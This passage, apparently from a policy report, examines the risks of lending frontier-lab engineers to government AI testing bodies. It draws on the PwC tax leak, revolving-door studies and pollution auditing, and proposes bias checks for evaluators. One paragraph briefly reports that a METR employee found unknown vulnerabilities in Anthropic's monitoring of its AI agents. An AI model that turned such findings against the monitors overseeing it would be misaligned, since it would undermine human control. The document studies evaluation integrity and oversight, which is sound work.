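By April 2016 the Australian Taxation Office had noticed companies trying to avoid the new law. It demanded documents from the big accountancy firms, but PwC withheld many of them by making thousands of claims of legal privilege, the right to keep legal advice confidential. By the end of 2017 the tax office had found hints that Collins had broken his agreement. Secrecy law prevented it from giving the Treasury details, so it could only express general concerns. In February 2018 Collins signed his third confidentiality agreement with the Treasury.

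The tax office did not refer him to the profession's regulator, the Tax Practitioners Board, until July 2020. The board ended his registration as a tax agent, barred him from reapplying for two years, and found that PwC had not managed its conflicts of interest adequately. The public learned of this in January 2023. That May a Senate committee released 144 pages of redacted emails. Afterwards PwC apologised and its chief executive, who had received some of Collins's emails, stood down. The firm later sold its government advisory business.

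PwC told the Senate that 63 people had received at least one email containing the confidential information. It argued that many of them might have done nothing wrong, because nothing in the email showed that anyone was breaking a confidence. This argument suited PwC, but it may be partly true. A testing body should mark its confidential material clearly, so that a lab engineer who is emailed some of it can't claim not to have known it was confidential.

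It is still unclear how far the information spread. PwC's international organisation hired the law firm Linklaters to investigate, then published a one-page statement that six people outside Australia should have questioned whether the information was confidential. The organisation refused to give the Senate the full report, according to the Parliament of Australia's *The PwC breach of confidentiality obligations*. In early 2024 the Australian Federal Police were still investigating and had been forced to end their own contracts with PwC, previously their internal auditor, according to The Canberra Times' *AFP has terminated all PwC contracts as investigation continues* (2024).

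The agreement Collins signed in 2013 did not stop him from sharing what he learned, but it made him easier to discipline. A testing body can learn more from how long it took to discover what he had done. A secondment agreement should let the host share suspicions with other agencies immediately, and require the lab to search its records and report what it finds. Australia changed the law in 2024 to increase penalties, strengthen its regulators and help agencies work together.

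### Going home

About a month before a secondee returns, the host should move them to work that involves no secrets, such as building tools or training staff. This takes up a twelfth of a one-year placement, but whatever the secondee knows about rivals' models will be at least a month old by the time they return.

At the exit interview, a permanent member of staff should go through the access log with the secondee and agree a written list of what remains confidential, and for how long. A release date is confidential until the model comes out, a test question until the host retires it, and classified information until the government declassifies it. The interviewer should also ask whether anyone at the lab has asked about the work. On the last day, the host should collect any devices and close every account. Hurel and colleagues recommend credentials that expire automatically and checks for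 dormant accounts, which would catch any accounts that people forget to close.

The secondee's next job matters more than the interview. If the engineer goes straight to the team that prepares Lab A's models for government tests, Lab A will benefit from the placement even if nobody intends it to. For six months to a year, the agreement should keep the engineer off that team and off any project that competes directly with a model they examined. The lab may object that this removes part of its reason for lending anyone, and the most interesting jobs may be closed to the engineer.

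The standard rules on leaving government will not control how a returning secondee uses the host's information. The UK's business appointment rules require civil servants to seek permission for many outside jobs taken within two years of leaving, or one year in more junior grades. The government can then impose a waiting period or a ban on lobbying. The rules have traditionally covered inward secondees too, except those who return to the employer that lent them and stay there for two years. An engineer lent by Lab A would therefore not normally need permission to return there, but would need it to move to Lab B six months later. The rules are not a statute, and the government has few ways to punish someone who has already left.

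Section 207 of title 18 of the US Code applies to people who return to an existing employer, because it restricts whom former federal employees may contact, not where they may work. They may never try to influence the government on someone else's behalf about a specific matter they worked on personally and substantially, such as a contract or an investigation of a named company. For matters that were only under their official responsibility in their last year, the ban lasts two years. Senior officials must also wait a year before lobbying their old agency about anything, but a Tech Force fellow at GS-14 would not normally be paid enough to count as senior.

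Section 207 would hardly affect a seconded evaluator who had followed the recusal rules. The engineer took no part in tests of Lab A's models, so they could generally contact CAISI about those models the day after returning. They could not lobby CAISI about a test of Lab B's model that they had worked on, but Lab A would rarely need them to. The section also lets them advise colleagues behind the scenes, and a lab would get most of the benefit that way. Section 207 may not cover guest researchers, and Congress has exempted participants in the Defense Department's exchange.

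AISI and CAISI would therefore each need their own clause. For a year after returning, the secondee should not represent the lab in any dealings with the host about evaluations.

### What the secondee remembers

A contract clause cannot make an engineer forget what they learned on secondment. After a year at AISI, they would know which attacks the testers try first, which ones the testers seldom have time for, and how much evidence it takes to alarm the directors. They could use this knowledge without breaking a promise or opening a file. When a colleague at Lab A asks whether a safeguard is good enough, the engineer will answer partly from what they saw at AISI, and may be unable to tell which part. The law generally lets people take their skill and experience to the next job, but it is hard to distinguish these from secrets.

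Some of this is welcome, since a lab that learns to test its own models better is likely to release safer ones. Jim Harra, then HMRC's head of business tax, acknowledged of the accountants that "Clearly, they do go back out with some expertise," according to Tax Journal. HMRC responded by watching what advice the firms gave afterwards. A testing body can similarly watch the home lab's results, and it can replace its own test questions and vary its attacks so that what the secondee learned becomes less useful. But it should assume from the start that the lab will eventually benefit from anything the secondee sees, and decide on that basis what to show them.

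## Judging whether outside ties distort the findings

To find out whether a secondee's tie to their lab has changed the testers' conclusions, a host has to compare people who have ties with people who don't. Recusals and confidentiality rules limit what the secondee can do for the lab, but they don't measure this effect.

Nobody appears to have published such a comparison for the people who evaluate AI models. Recent papers on independent auditing mostly propose rules. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends public registers of conflicts and cooling-off periods for people moving between auditors and labs, and notes that many experts on frontier AI own shares in the labs. In *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) warn that industry could capture evaluators who work on a lab's terms. Both concerns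 are reasonable, but neither paper measures how often ties change a result. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) models an evaluator that depends on the labs for its income, but only in a simulated market.

Public test results are not much help either, because developers and outsiders rarely report results for the same model on the same benchmark. Only 180 of the 49,865 model-benchmark pairs in the collection behind *Evaluation Cards* (2026) have results from both.

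The closest measurements are of AI models that grade other models' work. The judges in *AURA-Eval* (2026) came from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which had also made some of the models under test. For four of those models, the researchers took 250 samples and replaced the judge from the same company with one from DeepSeek. The share of samples rated safe fell for all four, by between 0.4 and 2.0 percentage points, but each difference was small enough to be due to chance. Afrasyab (2026), however, concluded in *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* that using a judge from the same provider changes how safe a model appears. Neither result is a good guide to how secondees would judge, because AI judges have no careers that their findings could affect.

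Better evidence about people comes from other fields, where researchers have followed officials and analysts into their next jobs.

### Examiners and analysts who joined firms they had judged

US patent examiners decide which inventions deserve patents, and some later join the law firms that file the applications. Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018), in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, linked about a million decisions to the examiners' later employers. Within each technical speciality, the patent office assigns applications roughly at random, so an examiner could not pick the easy ones from a favoured firm.

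Patent examiners who later joined a law firm had approved that firm's applications 12.6% to 17.6% more often than other firms' applications, a difference of 8.5 to 11.9 percentage points. The office approved 63% of applications overall.

Several of the paper's results count against the innocent explanation that examiners come to admire firms that send in good work and then apply to them. The examiners were also about 5 points more lenient towards other firms in the same postal district as their future employer, which they might equally have hoped to join. Leniency towards future employers averaged 16 points in years when private employers were hiring strongly and 7.4 points in weak years. The patents that examiners granted to future employers also received 21% to 27% fewer citations from later patents, which suggests that the inventions were less important.

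This can happen without a corrupt bargain, because an examiner who hopes for a job only has to avoid annoying the firm. Tabakovic and Wollmann do not conclude that governments should restrict such moves. The examiners who left for law firms had granted patents that attracted 6% to 9% more citations overall than their colleagues' patents, so a ban might drive away good people.

Credit rating shows a similar pattern. Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia (2016), in *Revolving doors on Wall Street*, studied analysts who left rating agencies to work for companies they had rated. They compared the ratings each analyst gave the future employer before changing jobs with other agencies' ratings of the same company. The analysts had inflated their future employers' ratings, and those ratings had become less informative about the companies' credit. The effect was modest, about 10% of a standard deviation according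 to Tabakovic and Wollmann.

Timing also seems to matter. Elisabeth Kempf found that Moody's analysts who left for companies they had rated were normally no worse at rating their future employers. Their performance on those employers' securities deteriorated only during their last year at the agency, according to ProMarket. For a secondee on a one-year placement, the whole placement is that last year.

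These three studies are the closest to a secondee's situation. In one respect they probably understate the incentive to favour an employer, because the examiners could only guess who might hire them, while a secondee already knows. But the studies measured favours to a future employer, which a secondee can't give directly if the host enforces recusal from the home lab's tests. Junior examiners also decide almost alone, since their supervisors mostly rubber-stamp their decisions, while a testing team can check its members' work.

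The remaining danger is that a secondee judges the home lab's rivals unfairly. Excessive harshness is the more obvious risk, but the postal-district result suggests that secondees could also be too lenient. There are few frontier labs, so the companies a host tests are also the secondee's most likely next employers. However, Cornaggia and colleagues found no inflated ratings for companies that the analysts did not join. A host should therefore check whether findings about rivals are too harsh or too lenient.

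### Lawyers who left the SEC

Officials who want a job in industry may also work harder to show how good they are. *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes?* (deHaan, Koh and colleagues, 2014) tested this on 336 trial lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial markets regulator. They worked on 284 civil cases about false accounting between 1990 and 2007, and 31% of the lawyers later joined private law firms.

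The study used three measures of toughness: the damages the SEC collected, whether prosecutors brought a parallel criminal case, and whether the SEC charged the chief executive personally. Lawyers who left for private firms had been at least as tough as their colleagues on all three. Those who joined firms that often defend clients against the SEC had been tougher. Cases handled by lawyers who joined a firm in the top quarter for such work had 28% higher damages than cases handled by those who joined a typical firm, and were roughly 7% more likely to have each of the other two outcomes.

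There were exceptions. Lawyers based in Washington who later joined the specialist firms were less likely to have handled cases with parallel criminal proceedings. Lawyers in their last year at the SEC charged fewer chief executives. Damages were lower when the defence firms employed many former SEC lawyers, which suggests that people who have already left can also have influence. A testing body should therefore watch its dealings with former secondees as well as current ones.

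The results don't really contradict the patent study, because no lawyer in the sample joined a firm they had litigated against. The results show that ambition can make officials tougher in general, but they can't show whether those officials would go easier on a company they expected to join.

The sample also includes only cases the SEC chose to bring. Michael Smallberg of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, did not dispute the findings, but told The New York Times that his group had found contacts between current and former SEC staff long before investigations reached litigation. A testing body that checked only its finished reports would have the same gap, because an evaluator can help a lab by never looking for a particular danger. Cox and Thomas (2019), in *Revolving Elites*, call the research on departing SEC staff inconclusive.

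The encouraging result for SEC lawyers applies poorly to secondees. An SEC lawyer who wins large damages shows their ability to firms that might hire them but don't yet know them. A lab already knows the engineer it seconds, and it may not value toughness towards AI companies.

The study's smaller test of lawyers who had come from private practice is more useful for judging former lab staff. It covered 195 lawyer-case pairings, 141 of them involving lawyers from law firms, and found no consistent difference in toughness. The sample was too small to rule out a slight effect, but the result gives some support to treating former lab employees, who have no job to return to, more leniently than secondees.

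### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The studies of job moves can't show what would happen if someone changed the incentives. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment that did change them, in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories there had to hire and pay private auditors to measure their pollution, and often paid them less than honest measurements would cost. The researchers worked with the state regulator to randomly assign about half of 473 plants to a new system, which ran for two years.

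Under the new system, the researchers chose each plant's auditor at random and paid the auditor from a central fund. The flat fee was 45,000 rupees, compared with about 24,000 in the ordinary market. Engineering colleges then made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

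Under the old system, 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed pollution within the legal limit. The new system cut these false readings by about 80%. The factories also polluted less, presumably because they expected the regulator to find out how much they polluted.

Some auditors worked under both systems in the same year and reported more truthfully when someone else chose and paid them, so the improvement did not come from replacing dishonest people with honest ones. A host should keep this in mind when a lab offers to send someone of exceptional integrity.

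The experiment is good evidence for letting the host choose the secondee and pay them directly. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) similarly recommends that evaluators inside labs be supported by a common fund that all the labs pay into and an independent body administers. But Duflo's team introduced the changes together, so they can't tell how much of the improvement came from the central fund and how much from the repeat visits. The old system was also extraordinarily bad, which left plenty of room for improvement.

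Paying secondees centrally would not remove their wish to return to the lab. There is also no agreed instrument for measuring how dangerous a model is, as there is for sulphur dioxide, so a second evaluation team can disagree with the first even if both are honest.

### Staff on loan in nuclear power and wartime government

The American nuclear industry has long relied on reviewers who return to the companies that lent them. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, the companies that ran nuclear plants founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. About every two years, it sends each plant a team of institute staff and experienced people on loan from other plants. The team watches the operators at work, compares what it sees with the industry's best practice and gives the plant a rating. A poor rating embarrasses the chief executive in front of their peers and can raise the plant's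 insurance costs.

The borrowed reviewers have a strong reason to be honest, because a serious accident at any plant would threaten all of them. They also know what a well-run control room looks like. But the institute keeps its plant reports confidential, so outsiders can't easily check whether reviewers go easy on each other. The reviews also don't guarantee that problems get fixed. The institute had criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years before the federal regulator shut it down in 1987, after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty.

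Frontier labs share some of this interest, since a disaster caused by one lab's model could bring stricter rules for all of them. But they compete for the same customers much more directly than most nuclear plants did when the system began, and an unreleased model contains more commercial secrets than a control room. Nuclear-style peer review is therefore better suited to reviewing general practices, such as how labs contain their AI agents, than to testing a rival's next release. Even in nuclear power, peer review only supplements a government regulator with its own inspectors.

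The wartime precedent is less reassuring. In both world wars, the US government filled its production agencies with business executives who took a dollar a year, or nothing, while their companies kept paying them. They knew how to run factories, and the government needed them quickly. In the Second World War, a Senate committee led by Harry Truman objected that the executives were helping to direct industries where their own employers competed for contracts. The committee thought most were honest but expected them to see problems as their companies did. Donald Nelson, who ran the War Production Board, replied that he could not get enough capable people on government salaries. Kupor made much the same argument for the Tech Force in 2026.

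The Defense Production Act of 1950 again allowed unpaid appointments from industry, but Congress tightened the rules in 1955 with amendments that required the government to publish each appointee's name and private employer in the Federal Register, its official journal. Appointees had to publish a list of their company posts and financial interests, though not the amounts, and update it every six months. On policy questions they could only advise salaried officials, who made the decisions.

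Disclosure alone didn't satisfy Congress, which also limited what the appointees could decide. The 1955 rule about advice is close to the one a testing body needs, where secondees would propose and permanent staff would judge. This history can't be used to measure bias, because nobody can know what other officials would have decided.

### Insulation or experience

The strictest answer to these risks is to keep industry out of evaluation altogether. When the UK renamed its AI Safety Institute, Heidy Khlaaf (2025) argued that safety evaluation "must be insulated from industry partnerships", because superficial scrutiny could allow flawed systems to be approved for military use before they were ready. Khlaaf is chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the large technology companies. Her argument clearly applies to a lab employee on a government testing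 team, though she was not writing about secondments.

The opposing argument is that evaluators who have never worked at a lab will miss more, and that missing a dangerous capability is no safer than hiding it out of bias. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) predicts that much of the most advanced evaluation work will always take place inside the leading companies. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) says that regulators can require an evaluation but rarely have the expertise to design one, though it also says that companies can't credibly evaluate their own products.

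There is little evidence on how much inexperienced teams miss, but it suggests that access may matter more than a career at a lab. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that in March 2026 one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its own AI agents and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. When METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, investigated the attack on Hugging Face that summer, they could not question the model involved, a problem that more lab experience would not have solved.

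This favours AI Now's position on who should judge a model. But AISI and CAISI depend on the labs' consent, so they cannot insulate themselves completely from the labs. They can still insulate the judgement of results while learning techniques from people who have worked at labs.

A host could also test whether it needs lab engineers. It could hide a dozen known faults in an openly available model, give permanent staff and lab engineers the same number of days to find them, and count how many each group found. If the permanent staff did about as well, the host would have little reason to accept the conflicts of interest that come with a secondment.

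### Four checks

A host that does borrow lab staff should check for bias in several ways, because each check misses something.

A second team with no lab ties should retest some of the same models. It should have as much time as the first team but not see the first team's results, so that it searches afresh and can find faults the first team missed or ignored. *Who Can Say No?* describes how NASA goes further with software that astronauts' lives depend on, giving the checking team separate managers and a separate budget.

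Testing every model twice would cost too much. *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (2026) proposes independent repeats for 2% of submissions, but at that rate a body that runs a few dozen evaluations a year would repeat less than one a year. Gujarat's 20% is a better starting point. The host should choose the models at random and tell the first team that its model will be retested only after it has finished.

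The second team should not know the first team's result, but whoever reviews the final report should know which authors have outside ties. RAND, an American research organisation, told the reviewers of *AI Security Priorities* (2026) about the authors' conflicts of interest before the review began, citing research that found such disclosure makes reviewers more careful.

**Thresholds fixed in advance** make it harder to adjust the standard to suit the result. Before the team sees the model, the host should record which tasks it will set, how many attempts the model gets and what would count as a serious result. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026), a study with a declared conflict of interest, registered its design and analysis before collecting data, and a fixed rule scored about 81% of the answers without anyone's judgement. Red-teaming is less predictable, so the team will sometimes find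 a danger nobody had planned for, and should then record why it departed from the plan.

**A log of changed conclusions** should record every change to the substance of a draft finding, along with the reason for the change, who asked for it and that person's employer. It should also list lines of inquiry the team dropped, since favouritism can begin with the choice of what to examine. Every few months, someone outside the team should count how many changes made findings milder for each lab and how many made them harsher. Many changes will be proper corrections. The log also can't capture a criticism that someone chose not to write down, so the host still needs a second team.

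**Comparing scores** is the most direct check. Suppose a secondee from Lab A and a permanent evaluator separately rate the same 20 faults in Lab B's models as serious or minor. Only the permanent evaluator's ratings count towards the report. The secondee rates 12 faults as serious and the permanent evaluator rates 8 as serious.

| | Permanent evaluator says serious | Permanent evaluator says minor |
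|---|---|---|
| Secondee says serious | 7 | 5 |
| Secondee says minor | 1 | 7 |

The secondee's apparent harshness toward a competitor is not nearly enough to justify accusing anyone of bias. The two people agree about 14 of the faults, and the secondee was harsher on five of the other six. If both applied the same standard, each disagreement would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. Six tosses would split at least as unevenly as five to one, in either direction, about 22% of the time (14 in 64).

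With 40 faults and the same proportions, the disagreements would split ten to two, and a split at least that uneven would happen by chance only about 4% of the time. Most researchers would take that as evidence of a real difference, provided the faults were independent, which they probably wouldn't be if all 40 came from two or three models.

Even a real difference would not prove bias. The secondee may be stricter with everyone, or may recognise dangers that the permanent evaluator doesn't. To check, the host could have both people rate 20 faults in models from companies that don't compete with Lab A, which is roughly how Cornaggia's team separated favouritism from an analyst's general habits. Suppose the secondee rates 11 of those faults as serious and the permanent evaluator again rates 8. The gap is 15 percentage points for these companies and 20 for Lab B, so only the extra 5 points,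 or one fault, would suggest hostility to a rival.

A bias as small as the patent examiners' would be very hard to detect this way. If permanent staff rated 40% of faults as serious and secondees 50%, and the two groups rated different faults, the host would need nearly 400 ratings from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard. Fewer ratings would be needed if both groups rated the same faults, but probably still more than one secondee could produce in a year. The comparison also can't show whether secondees favour their home lab, because the recusal rules keep them away from its models.

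A host should therefore treat a result like the first one as a reason to recheck the five faults that the secondee rated more harshly, which might take an afternoon. It should keep each secondee's ratings after they leave and add them to the next one's. AISI and CAISI could also agree on a common rating scale and combine their figures without naming the people or the labs.
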